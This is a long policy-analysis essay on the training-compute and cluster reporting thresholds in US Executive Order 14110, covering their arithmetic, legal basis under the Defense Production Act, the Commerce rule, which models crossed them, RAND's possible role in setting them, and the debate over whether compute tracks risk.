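Biological sequence data are the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins. The order includes a networking condition because a building full of poorly connected chips is much less useful for a large run. The count covers both integer (whole-number) and floating-point operations, so developers could not avoid the rule by changing the number format.

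These thresholds did not match the definition very well. Developers had to report a harmless model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they did not have to report a model trained with half that many, even if it could help someone build a weapon. A biology model with one billion parameters could also require a report, despite being far too small and specialised to meet the definition. In practice, the order used training compute as an easily measured proxy for risk.

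### A month on 100,000 chips

The thresholds for models and clusters fit together. The time a cluster needs for a training run is

time = training compute ÷ (maximum speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the run achieves. At 40%, a cluster exactly at the threshold would reach 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

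An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the cluster would need about 100,000 H100s. With a register of such clusters, the government would therefore have known who could train a reportable model within a month. A cluster of 25,000 H100s could complete the same run in nearly four months, and the developer would have to report the model but not the cluster.

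The order did not specify a number format for measuring a cluster's speed. An H100 runs about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold if speed were measured with 8-bit numbers.

When the order was issued, 10^26 operations was well beyond the training compute of any known model. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 had used about a fifth as much, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, announced five weeks after the order, about half. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s, the predecessor of the H100, for 90 to 100 days. Their combined maximum speed was about 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second, roughly a thirteenth of the cluster threshold. Epoch AI's total for GPT-4 implies that the chips averaged about a third of that speed during training.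 At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about 15 months to reach 10^26 operations on the same chips.

The biology threshold was a thousand times lower. A hundred H100s could reach it in 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, which Epoch AI describes as the general industry price, the run would cost about $140,000. A start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford that.

### What the reports had to contain

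Developers had to describe any training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and what physical and digital security protected the weights.

The remaining information concerned red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. The standards agency NIST had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help non-state groups obtain biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. They also had to describe what they had done to make the model safer. The order did not require companies to run these tests in the meantime.

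The duty to report clusters was simpler and applied to more people. Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large enough cluster had to disclose its existence, location and total computing power, even if they never trained a model on it.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

A foreign developer can rent American chips without an office or staff in the United States. The order placed the reporting duty for these customers on the cloud company, much as Egan and Heim had suggested ten days earlier. It told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their services to train large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. Each report would have to identify the customer and disclose the training run.

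Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to supply the same information, so that customers could not use them to hide their identities. American cloud companies would have to prohibit resale by any reseller that refused, which was the closest section 4.2 came to a ban. Commerce also had to propose identity checks on the resellers' foreign customers, including their names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses.

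The interim test for a foreign customer was narrower than the one for an American developer. It covered only training runs that needed more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. A foreign customer could have trained on 25,000 H100s for four months without triggering a report, while an American company doing the same would have had to file one.

These cloud rules relied on the president's emergency powers over foreign threats, under a national emergency over cyberattacks in force since 2015. They would not bind cloud companies until Commerce issued final regulations, which it had not done when the order ended.

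### A Korean War law applied to AI

A president generally cannot impose new duties on private companies without authority from Congress. To require the reports from developers and cluster owners, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War so the government could obtain the goods it needed for defence. The act lets a president require companies to fill certain defence orders before others. It also lets the president demand information needed to administer it, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

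Ashley Mehra (2025) argued that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act too far. She was then a law student at Yale, and wrote *Executive Orders on AI* as a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University. She accepted that the act's clause on information was broad, but argued that the information had to serve the act's main purpose of securing goods and services for national defence. Past presidents had used the act to build up mineral stockpiles, speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline and obtain ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic, whereas AI was not in short supply. She thought the government wanted the reports mainly to prepare for future regulation.

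Mehra also thought the order might not survive in court. Under the major questions doctrine, judges hesitate to find a power of great economic or political importance in a statute that does not clearly grant it. She suggested the reports might be costly enough to raise that problem, but she had no figures. Commerce estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year for all companies combined. If there were 15 companies, that would be about 330 hours each, a very small burden for a company able to spend more than $100 million on a training run.

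She is less convincing about the purpose of the reports. To show that they had little to do with defence, she quoted passages about fraud, discrimination, displaced workers and labels for AI-generated content. Those passages come from the order's introduction and general principles. Section 4.2's own stated purpose is to ensure that safe and reliable AI is available, including for national defence and the protection of critical infrastructure.

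Commerce had made the government's case four months earlier, when it proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). It said manufacturers were using AI to make military equipment more accurate, help satellites and radar pick out signals, and speed up the response to cyberattacks. More general models could improve these products further. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies could build such models, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work. It might then encourage the development of particular kinds of model.

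This is a reasonable argument for studying the AI industry, which the act expressly allows. It is a weaker argument for requiring regular reports on whether a model can copy itself. Commerce argued that enemies might use dual-use models to develop weapons and that the defence industry had to be ready. But by that reasoning, a president could use the act to demand reports on almost any technology an enemy might misuse.

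The two sides were closer than Mehra's criticism suggests. She thought President Trump could probably use the same act to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities if he tied the demand to specific foreign threats. Section 4.2 already required companies to report how they protected their training runs and model weights, so a narrower version more clearly connected to defence might have met much of her objection. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

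### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Commerce Department began with a survey run by its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls and already had a programme for surveying industries important to defence. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the bureau sent mandatory questions to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models.

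The rule the bureau proposed on 11 September would have made reporting a continuing duty. Every three months, a company would notify the bureau by email of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large enough cluster, that it had or planned within the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The six-month outlook mattered because a company with 100,000 H100s could start and finish a reportable run between two quarterly notices. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

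Section 4.2 required Commerce to revise the technical conditions regularly, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The proposed rule kept the 10^26 threshold for models but changed the test for clusters. It raised the required networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data centre. It also excluded sparsity, a way of skipping some calculations that can double a chip's advertised speed. It still did not specify whether to measure computing speed with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

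The proposal was clearer about how to count training compute. A multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, as it does in the usual formula for language models. Developers would have to include later stages of training, such as fine-tuning, in their totals. Models trained mainly on biological data would have a separate survey.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. This range is strangely wide, given that the department had surveyed the industry eight months earlier. Commerce also said that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the compute used for "all or virtually all models in use", citing public research by Epoch AI.

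The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that the proposed rule would help ensure that AI systems could withstand cyberattacks and carried little risk of misuse by foreign adversaries or non-state groups. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

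Commerce expected the number of companies affected to grow, but said that updating the thresholds might limit the increase. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) later projected that about 30 notable models would have passed a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The estimates for 2027 ranged from about 10 to 80, depending on investment and how many developers stayed near the frontier. Commerce could have raised the threshold in response without a new law.

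In November 2024, Trump won the presidential election after promising to repeal Executive Order 14110. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the Commerce Department's reporting rule as a proposal that month. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had issued a final rule.

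The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports on AI, but it did not repeal the Defense Production Act. Commerce's power to survey industry under that act came from a 2012 executive order. Another president could therefore restore the reports without going to Congress, although the legal objections would return.

### Whether any model crossed the thresholds

At least one model passed the biology threshold while the order was in force. Fortune (2024) reported on 25 June that EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, had created ESM3, a model for designing proteins. The company hoped researchers would eventually be able to describe a protein's properties, such as its function and toxicity to humans, and get back the DNA needed to make it. According to Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers used more than 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold, and believed this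 was the most compute ever used to train a biological model.

The biology rule covered only models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examines the gap this left, among other weaknesses. If a developer trained a general model with 5 × 10^25 operations and spent a tenth of them on biological sequences, that tenth would be 50 times the biology threshold. The developer would still not have to report the model, because most of its data would not be biological and its total compute would be below 10^26 operations.

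Whether any model passed the main threshold of 10^26 operations before the order was revoked depends on whether one counts released models or training runs. By Epoch AI's estimates, no model released before the revocation passed it. The first to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released a month later, in February 2025.

But xAI had done most of the training earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reported Musk's announcement in early January that pretraining, the main stage of training, was complete and had used ten times as much compute as Grok-2. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-2 took 3.0 × 10^25 operations, so Grok 3's pretraining would have taken about 3 × 10^26, three times the threshold. Epoch AI's estimate for the finished model is 4.6 × 10^26. Even if Musk was wrong about the date, the cluster of about 100,000 H100s, at 40% utilisation, could have done only about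 1.3 × 10^26 operations between the revocation and the end of February. If these estimates are even roughly right, the run must have crossed 10^26 while the order was in force.

OpenAI may have crossed the threshold several months earlier with GPT-4.5, also released in February 2025. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at only 6.4 × 10^25 operations, but labels this a low-precision estimate. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the company used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At 40% utilisation, even the low end of both ranges gives 1.2 × 10^26. A run of that size would have stayed below the threshold only if utilisation was less than 32%, slightly worse than the figure implied for GPT-4. Epoch AI says it has better evidence about GPT-4.5's chips and training time than about its total operations,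 so the higher figure deserves more weight.

If these estimates are right, both companies should have told Commerce about their runs, starting at the planning stage. It is not publicly known whether they did. The Defense Production Act keeps answers to such surveys confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

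## How the thresholds reached the order

Executive Order 14110 gives no source for its thresholds. The president of RAND recommended a similar reporting rule to the Senate six months before President Biden signed the order, and another RAND researcher publicly proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations six weeks before the signing. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had helped to write the order, and Senator Ted Cruz made the same allegation the following year. There is good evidence that RAND contributed to the reporting rules, but much less that RAND or any other think tank chose the thresholds.

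### Two testimonies from RAND

In *Artificial Intelligence*, his testimony to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee on 19 April, Matheny (2023) suggested ways for the Defense Department to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors". One was to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. His examples of "large" were more than 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters.

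The figure for training runs looks ten times higher than the one in the order, but that depends on what a bit operation is, and Matheny did not define it. The Commerce Department's chip rules of October 2022 offer a clue. They rated a chip by multiplying its operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on, so an operation on 16-bit numbers counted twice as much as one on 8-bit numbers. If Matheny was measuring training runs in the same way, which is only an assumption, then

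ordinary operations = bit operations ÷ bits per number

and with 16-bit numbers his threshold comes to 10^27 ÷ 16, or about 6 × 10^25.

| Meaning of "bit operations" | Matheny's threshold in ordinary operations | Compared with the order's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| The same as ordinary operations | 10^27 | 10 times as high |
| Operations × 8 bits | 1.3 × 10^26 | slightly higher |
| Operations × 16 bits | 6.3 × 10^25 | about three-fifths |
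| Operations × 32 bits | 3.1 × 10^25 | about a third |

Every figure in the table exceeds Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. But Matheny's limit of 100 billion parameters would have covered GPT-3, which was then almost three years old.

Five months later, Jeff Alstott (2023), a senior information scientist at RAND, gave a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee a clearer number in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. He used plain "operations" and described 10^26 as "several times larger than any AI system made before". The order used the same number to trigger reports, but Alstott wanted it to trigger a duty to protect models from theft, which would apply both to the people handling the code and to those running the hardware.

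He also proposed that owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, which was ten times Matheny's figure and, if the chips were H100s, about a tenth of the order's. Running at 40% of their top speed, 1,000 H100s would take almost eight years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, 10,000 would take nine and a half months, and a cluster at the order's threshold would take about a month. Both RAND proposals would have covered the cluster that OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, which was well below the order's threshold.

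Neither testimony includes the order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, although Alstott devoted two of his six recommendations to biosecurity. He told the senators that models could already help nonstate groups carry out biological attacks. If he was right, a threshold several times above any existing model was an odd starting point, because the security duties he proposed would not have applied to the models that worried him.

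### Other routes to 10^26

An administration official explained that the government had set the threshold to exclude existing models and cover the next generation. That does not show who proposed the number, but anyone with that aim who wanted a power of ten had little alternative to 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4. Training compute for the largest models was doubling about every seven months, and on that trend a developer would pass 10^26 about 16 months after GPT-4 and 10^27 more than three years after it. No known training run has reached 10^27 yet. Several people could therefore have chosen 10^26 independently, so Alstott's use of it is weak evidence that the order's number came from him.

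The White House had adopted the same aim before Alstott testified. On 21 July 2023 it announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to measures such as testing models before release and protecting their weights. The commitments that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than those already available, including GPT-4. They did not include a compute threshold. But once officials wanted to impose legal duties on roughly the same future models, they needed a way to identify them in advance, and training compute was the obvious candidate.

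"Frontier AI Regulation", a paper published that month and led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold above which a model might be dangerous enough to regulate. Whittlestone and Shavit were among its many co-authors, as were employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper proposed that developers register with regulators and report to them, and it discussed licences as a stronger option. It came out more than two months before Alstott used the number, so anyone drafting the order could have taken the number from it.

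In May, OpenAI's leaders had suggested that an international authority should oversee projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as compute, though they gave no figure. Microsoft had proposed licences that same month for the most capable models and for the data centres that ran them. By the summer of 2023, companies and researchers shared the idea of a compute threshold, and many of the people involved knew one another. Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, who co-wrote "Frontier AI Regulation", had previously worked with Anderljung at GovAI.

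The timing also makes Alstott's influence harder to establish. When the White House announced the voluntary commitments, it said it was already developing an executive order. If RAND was advising on drafts by September, Alstott may have been repeating a number that officials had already discussed with him. He could have influenced the officials, they could have influenced him, or both.

### An unlikely law

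The choice of the Defense Production Act is better evidence of RAND's influence than the choice of 10^26, because it was much less obvious. *AI Policy Levers*, published by GovAI in March 2021, reviewed ten ways the US government might use existing law to influence AI. Fischer, Leung and colleagues ranked them by how likely the government was to use them explicitly for national security, and the act came eighth, below secrecy orders on patents. They thought the government was unlikely to use it for AI unless security concerns rose substantially.

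Fischer and colleagues found it hard to imagine why or how the government would apply the act to AI at that time. They thought the most plausible use was to prioritise the design and manufacture of specialised chips for the government. They also considered recruiting leading AI researchers into a reserve of industry experts who serve in government during an emergency, but the reserve takes only volunteers, and many top researchers did not want to work for the military. Their summary of the act's possible uses does not include requiring companies to report training runs.

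Two years later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Matheny recommended using the Defense Production Act in that way. He knew the earlier review, since its authors, who included Saif Khan of CSET, thanked him for his comments. The order followed Matheny's plan quite closely, using the act to require reports on both training runs and computing clusters, a combination far more distinctive than a threshold set at a power of ten.

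This still does not prove that officials got the idea from Matheny. The Commerce Department already used the act to survey industries important to defence, so a government lawyer looking for a way to collect information without new legislation could have thought of it independently. Matheny had also addressed his advice to the Defense Department, but Biden gave the task to Commerce.

### From think tanks to the White House and back

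Matheny had recently worked in the White House. According to ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, he was a deputy assistant to the president, coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, and was deputy director for national security at the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He held these posts from March 2021 to June 2022. He became RAND's president in July 2022, according to RAND's *Jason Matheny* (2023), so he had been out of government for 16 months when Biden signed the order.

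While in the White House, Matheny hired Buchanan from CSET, which Matheny had founded. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records of the appointment that the newspaper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan served as director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. By December 2024, when he gave the interview in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he was the White House special adviser on AI and worked in the chief of staff's office.

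Alstott made a similar move in the other direction, from government to RAND. He managed research programmes at IARPA, the intelligence research agency that Matheny once ran, then worked at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and at the National Security Council, where he had the same title as Buchanan. His testimony does not include the dates.

Khan moved into government soon after completing his supply-chain studies for CSET. Tarun Chhabra, who had also been at CSET, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security in 2021. In his ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan named Khan, Chhabra, Chris McGuire and Teddy Collins as members of a small group that arrived that year already convinced that computing power was important.

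Their main achievement was the chip controls of October 2022. The influence of think-tank analysis on these controls is unusually easy to trace, because some of the people who had written it were by then in government. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that "the theory was worked out long before", and that many of them had written about it in 2019 and 2020. Putting it into practice took much longer. He recalled a meeting at which someone congratulated "Professor Buchanan" on his theory and told him that they were doing practice. He gave much of the credit to Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, who backed the group while most of the White House was occupied with Covid-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine.

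Even this group got some of its numbers wrong at first. Buchanan said that, given another chance, he would have adopted the government's 2023 measure of chip performance a year earlier. His recollections suggest that analysts can persuade officials to regulate compute well before anyone has settled on the right technical threshold.

Buchanan said much less about outside analysts when he discussed the AI order itself. In the CSIS interview, he described it as a narrower and more concrete version of the administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and said the same people had written the administration's AI documents. He said the order dealt with health care, hiring, housing and public safety, and with "some national security, but not a ton". That is a fair description of the whole order, but the blueprint had no compute threshold, so it cannot be the source of the thresholds in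 section 4.2.

Careers like these show how RAND's advice could have reached the people writing the order, though not what those officials did with any advice they received. In 2023 Matheny and Alstott already knew White House staff, and Matheny had previously hired the staff's leading adviser on AI.

### What RAND wrote

In September 2024, Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about Politico's findings (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to his letter, Politico had reported that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's post) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the thresholds. Cruz also wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order, and that a RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations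 for some provisions.

RAND gave a slightly different account in September 2025. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, a spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. All these statements could be true, since Matheny might have known about work that others did, and a researcher might regard several pages of suggested wording as technical analysis.

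Cruz and RAND agree that RAND contributed but differ over how much. Neither quotes a draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether RAND proposed 10^26, gave officials a range to choose from, or commented on a number already in the text. Cruz relied on Politico for his account of the drafting, so his letter does not independently confirm Politico's reporting.

RAND regularly advises the government and runs four federally funded research centres for it. Alstott's written testimony in September 2023 does not mention any work on the order, but if he was already helping with it, the senators hearing his recommendations would have had good reason to want to know.

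### Cruz's test of the six recommendations

Cruz also wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" Alstott had made to the Senate.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips must report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Required reports on much larger clusters and planned identity checks for foreign cloud customers, but set no security standard for clusters | Partly |
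| Developers must protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Used the same number, but developers only had to report what protection they had | Partly |
| Independent assessors must review frontier models before and during training and before release, and unsafe models could be held back | Required developers to report their own test results, with no approval needed | No |
| Companies and government agencies get a safe harbour for sharing safety and security problems | Created no general safe harbour | No |
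| Gene-synthesis companies and makers of synthesis machines must know their customers | Called for screening standards that included customer checks, with conditions on federal research money | Partly |
| Suppliers must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, for example 50 base pairs | Called for screening standards, but set no length | Partly |

The order differed most from Alstott's proposal on independent assessment. Alstott compared such assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches and wanted the reviews to continue throughout a training run. If a model was not safe enough, its developer might have to stop developing or releasing it until the problems were solved. In practice this would have been close to requiring a licence, which the order did not do.

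The safe harbour would have let companies report problems to one another and to the government without being punished for it. The order's closest provisions were an advisory board on AI in critical infrastructure and a programme to track clinical errors involving AI, but neither gave AI developers the general protection Alstott had in mind.

Alstott's biosecurity proposals did better. Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, and screening is meant to stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. Section 4.4 of the order, as issued, called for a framework to encourage suppliers to screen purchases. Agencies that funded life-sciences research then had to require recipients to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. Alstott wanted to bind every supplier, but a buyer spending private money could still use one that didn't follow it.

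The order therefore covered the subjects of at least five of the six recommendations, but it weakened or narrowed every one it took up. Cruz's claim is true only if "captures" means little more than covering the same topics. RAND need not have written the text for the two to overlap in this way, because several of the ideas were older than Alstott's testimony. Khan had proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies in January 2021, and the US government had issued guidance on screening synthetic DNA in 2010.

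Cruz also made the order sound broader than it was. He told Matheny that the order empowered officials to monitor all companies developing an AI model or even considering developing one. Two days before his letter, Commerce had estimated that no more than 15 companies would have to report.

### Who paid the analysts

Cruz found RAND's role in the order unsurprising, partly because of its ties to AI companies. Much of that argument concerned Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he put it towards a research fund and training in technology policy. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* records a further $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, recommended the April gift. He had also commented on GovAI's review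 in 2021.

Cruz called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms such as Anthropic and OpenAI. That is wrong, since most of its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, but Moskovitz did have a financial connection to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner reports that he was a major investor in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. In 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

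Matheny had his own link to Anthropic as a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was created to help oversee the company. Anthropic announced the trust on 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified. A year later, Cruz wrote as though Matheny were still a trustee, but Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023. He was therefore a trustee when Biden signed the order, and Anthropic was one of the few companies that would likely have to report under it.

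The Examiner's records concern Buchanan's appointment to the White House, which the Examiner connects with the earlier chip export controls. It does not discuss the order's thresholds. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits after he moved to the White House. But the federal government reimbursed Georgetown every month, as is common under the law that lets agencies borrow university staff, so taxpayers bore the cost. The Examiner also points out that donors often support people who already agree with them.

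Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no laws or ethics rules, that he had "answered only to President Biden" and his senior aides, and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Since leaving government, Buchanan has advised Anthropic and other companies, as he disclosed in the ChinaTalk interview. That work came too late to explain what he did in 2023, but it is part of why critics distrust how easily people move between these institutions.

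The argument about money soon spread beyond RAND. Two weeks before the order, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune about a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Many had come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and Cruz noted that Matheny sat on its board. In Fortune (2025), the critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt argued that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that the organization believed technology had greatly improved human well-being and that AI had enormous potential.

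Funding on this scale can affect which ideas reach Washington. It lets people work on a problem for years, so they have a proposal ready when officials suddenly want advice. This seems a more likely form of influence than a donor asking for a particular threshold, and nobody in the dispute has produced evidence of such a request.

Cruz went further and argued that the order protected powerful, established AI companies. The thresholds do not fit that theory well, because they placed the reporting duty on the largest developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and exempted almost every smaller competitor. Alstott's proposal for independent assessments might have done more to help large companies, which could better withstand long reviews and delays, but the order left it out. A company might still have welcomed reporting as a first step towards licences, but the records that Cruz and the Examiner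 cite do not show that any did.

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to identify everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. A complete answer that included the drafts would settle most of the dispute. Without that, the best evidence may be in the Biden White House's files, which the public can begin to request under the Freedom of Information Act in January 2030, five years after Biden left office.

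## Does training compute track danger? Hooker's critique and the replies

Executive Order 14110 did not explain why a model trained with more than 10^26 operations deserved more attention than one trained with fewer. Within days, eight scholars pointed out in Stanford HAI's *Decoding the White House AI Executive Order's Achievements* that the order justified neither the use of compute nor the particular values, though they recognised 10^26 from "Frontier AI Regulation". They wrote that "FLOPS are easy to measure, substantive risk is not," and asked why the government should look hardest at the models that had cost the most to train rather than those that had done the most harm. Programs that discover toxic chemicals or predict the shapes of proteins, they argued, might be much more dangerous, and they need far less compute.

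In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, written the day after the order, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani doubted that a compute threshold, or any other test fixed in advance, could show how risky an individual model would be. They still thought the reports might give the government a better overall picture. Their main worry was that once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model cheaply, perhaps into something that behaves very differently, and nobody has to register the result.

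According to JD Supra, the early opposition came mostly from open-source developers and venture capitalists. The AI researcher Andrew Ng thought rules based on a model's size were an overreaction. He and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, such as medical devices, and not the underlying models. That approach makes sense for harms that depend on how people use a model. It is less useful if a criminal steals a model that can help make a weapon, because there is then no licensed application to regulate.

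In December 2023 Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, proposed another test as a compromise to the negotiators of the EU's AI Act. Every foundation model would have to meet transparency requirements, and stricter duties would apply once a model had a significant impact on society. The weakness of this test is that a regulator can measure a model's impact only after people have started using it. Rishi Bommasani, who led the centre's work on society, also helped write the Stanford HAI article and the essay with Narayanan and Kapoor, so these early academic objections were less independent than they look.

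### Small models that beat large ones

The fullest critique was *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), published in July 2024. Sara Hooker then ran the research arm of Cohere, which develops language models. She examined the thresholds in the US order and the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. She concluded that both thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail.

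Hooker first argues that the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On a public leaderboard of language models that Hooker examined, the best scores for models with no more than 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years.

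She attributes these gains to better data, methods and network designs. Developers remove duplicates from their training text, use a large model's answers to teach a small one, and let models use tools or look up documents. Many of these improvements add little or nothing to training compute, and some reduce it.

The examples are less damaging than they appear, because they compare parameters and the thresholds count operations. Falcon's developer trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama-3 8B. The usual formula gives

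Falcon 180B: 6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama-3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama-3 8B therefore had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but about a fifth of its training compute. Less compute still produced a better model, but the gap in compute was much smaller than the gap in parameters. Leaderboard scores can also rise because the training data includes the test questions.

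Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI replied to Hooker in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that better methods gradually reduce the compute needed for a given ability. But they argue that a developer cannot just use less compute and keep the same ability, because with the same methods a smaller training run will generally produce a weaker model. They regard efficiency gains as ordinary progress, not a way to evade the law.

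Transformer's October 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the best language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, even if some small models beat some large ones. That was a fair description at the time but is less accurate now, since GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and, according to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

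How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If small models keep matching the previous year's large ones, a fixed threshold will miss many smaller models with an ability that first appeared above it. It could still alert the government when an ability first appears, which is the only use Transformer set out to defend.

### What scale can predict

Hooker's second argument is that nobody can reliably say which abilities will appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict a model's error on text, but a government is more interested in whether the model can find flaws in software. Hooker notes that researchers often derive these laws from fewer than 100 models, since every data point requires a whole training run. Performance at writing code has risen fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have been much more erratic.

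*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article by Matteo Pistillo and colleagues, including Heim, uses GPT-3 to illustrate the difficulty. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped and then kept improving. Some researchers think such jumps are an illusion created by tests that accept only exact answers, and that giving partial credit would show steady progress. Pistillo and colleagues reply that people often need exact answers. A cyberattack would also need that exactness to work.

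Heim and Koessler concede much of this, calling compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They say that compute correlates with error, error with ability, and ability with risk, but that each correlation is imperfect. Risk also depends on who wants to cause harm and how well society can defend itself.

Nobody has measured the whole chain, but a simple calculation shows how quickly it could weaken. Suppose that each correlation is 0.8, which is strong, and that each step affects only the next. The correlation between compute and risk is then

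0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

Squaring that figure gives 0.26, so compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Hooker thinks a government that cannot predict what happens at 10^26 has no scientific basis for choosing that number. Heim and Koessler see the uncertainty as the reason to watch models larger than any before, because these may have unseen dangerous abilities. Their argument supports a threshold somewhat above the largest existing model, which is roughly how an administration official explained the order's number. It does not show that danger begins at 10^26, and Hooker is right that the order gave no evidence for that.

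### Disagreements about the count

Hooker also thought the rules left companies too much freedom in how they counted compute. She cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. Narayanan and colleagues had similarly predicted that if reporting was burdensome, some developers would try to stay just below the threshold.

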